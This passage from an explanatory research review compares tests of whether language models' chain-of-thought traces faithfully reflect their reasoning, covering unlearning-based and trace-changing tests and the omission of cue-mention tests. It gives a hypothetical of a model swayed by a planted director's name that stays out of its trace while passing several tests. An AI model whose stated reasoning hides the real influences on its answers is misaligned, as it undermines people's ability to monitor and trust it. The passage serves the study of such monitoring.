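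They recommend the parametric test as the most reliable target. Training on it improved the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), compared with 67% among the trace-changing tests, but most of the changes were small. The parametric test also relies on unlearning, which creates a problem one might expect from the random-rationale experiments. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) made models unlearn irrelevant facts or shuffled words instead of the reasoning, and still got substantial faithfulness scores. Some answers seem to change because unlearning disrupts the model in general.

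Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no test provides a gold standard. They also left out tests of whether a trace mentions a planted cue, because the results depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. This omission matters for monitoring. If the director's name prompts a model to complain about the plot, its trace could do well on the truncation, mistake and paraphrase tests without mentioning the name. It would still fail the simulator's test, because it wouldn't help anyone predict that a different director's name would have changed the verdict.
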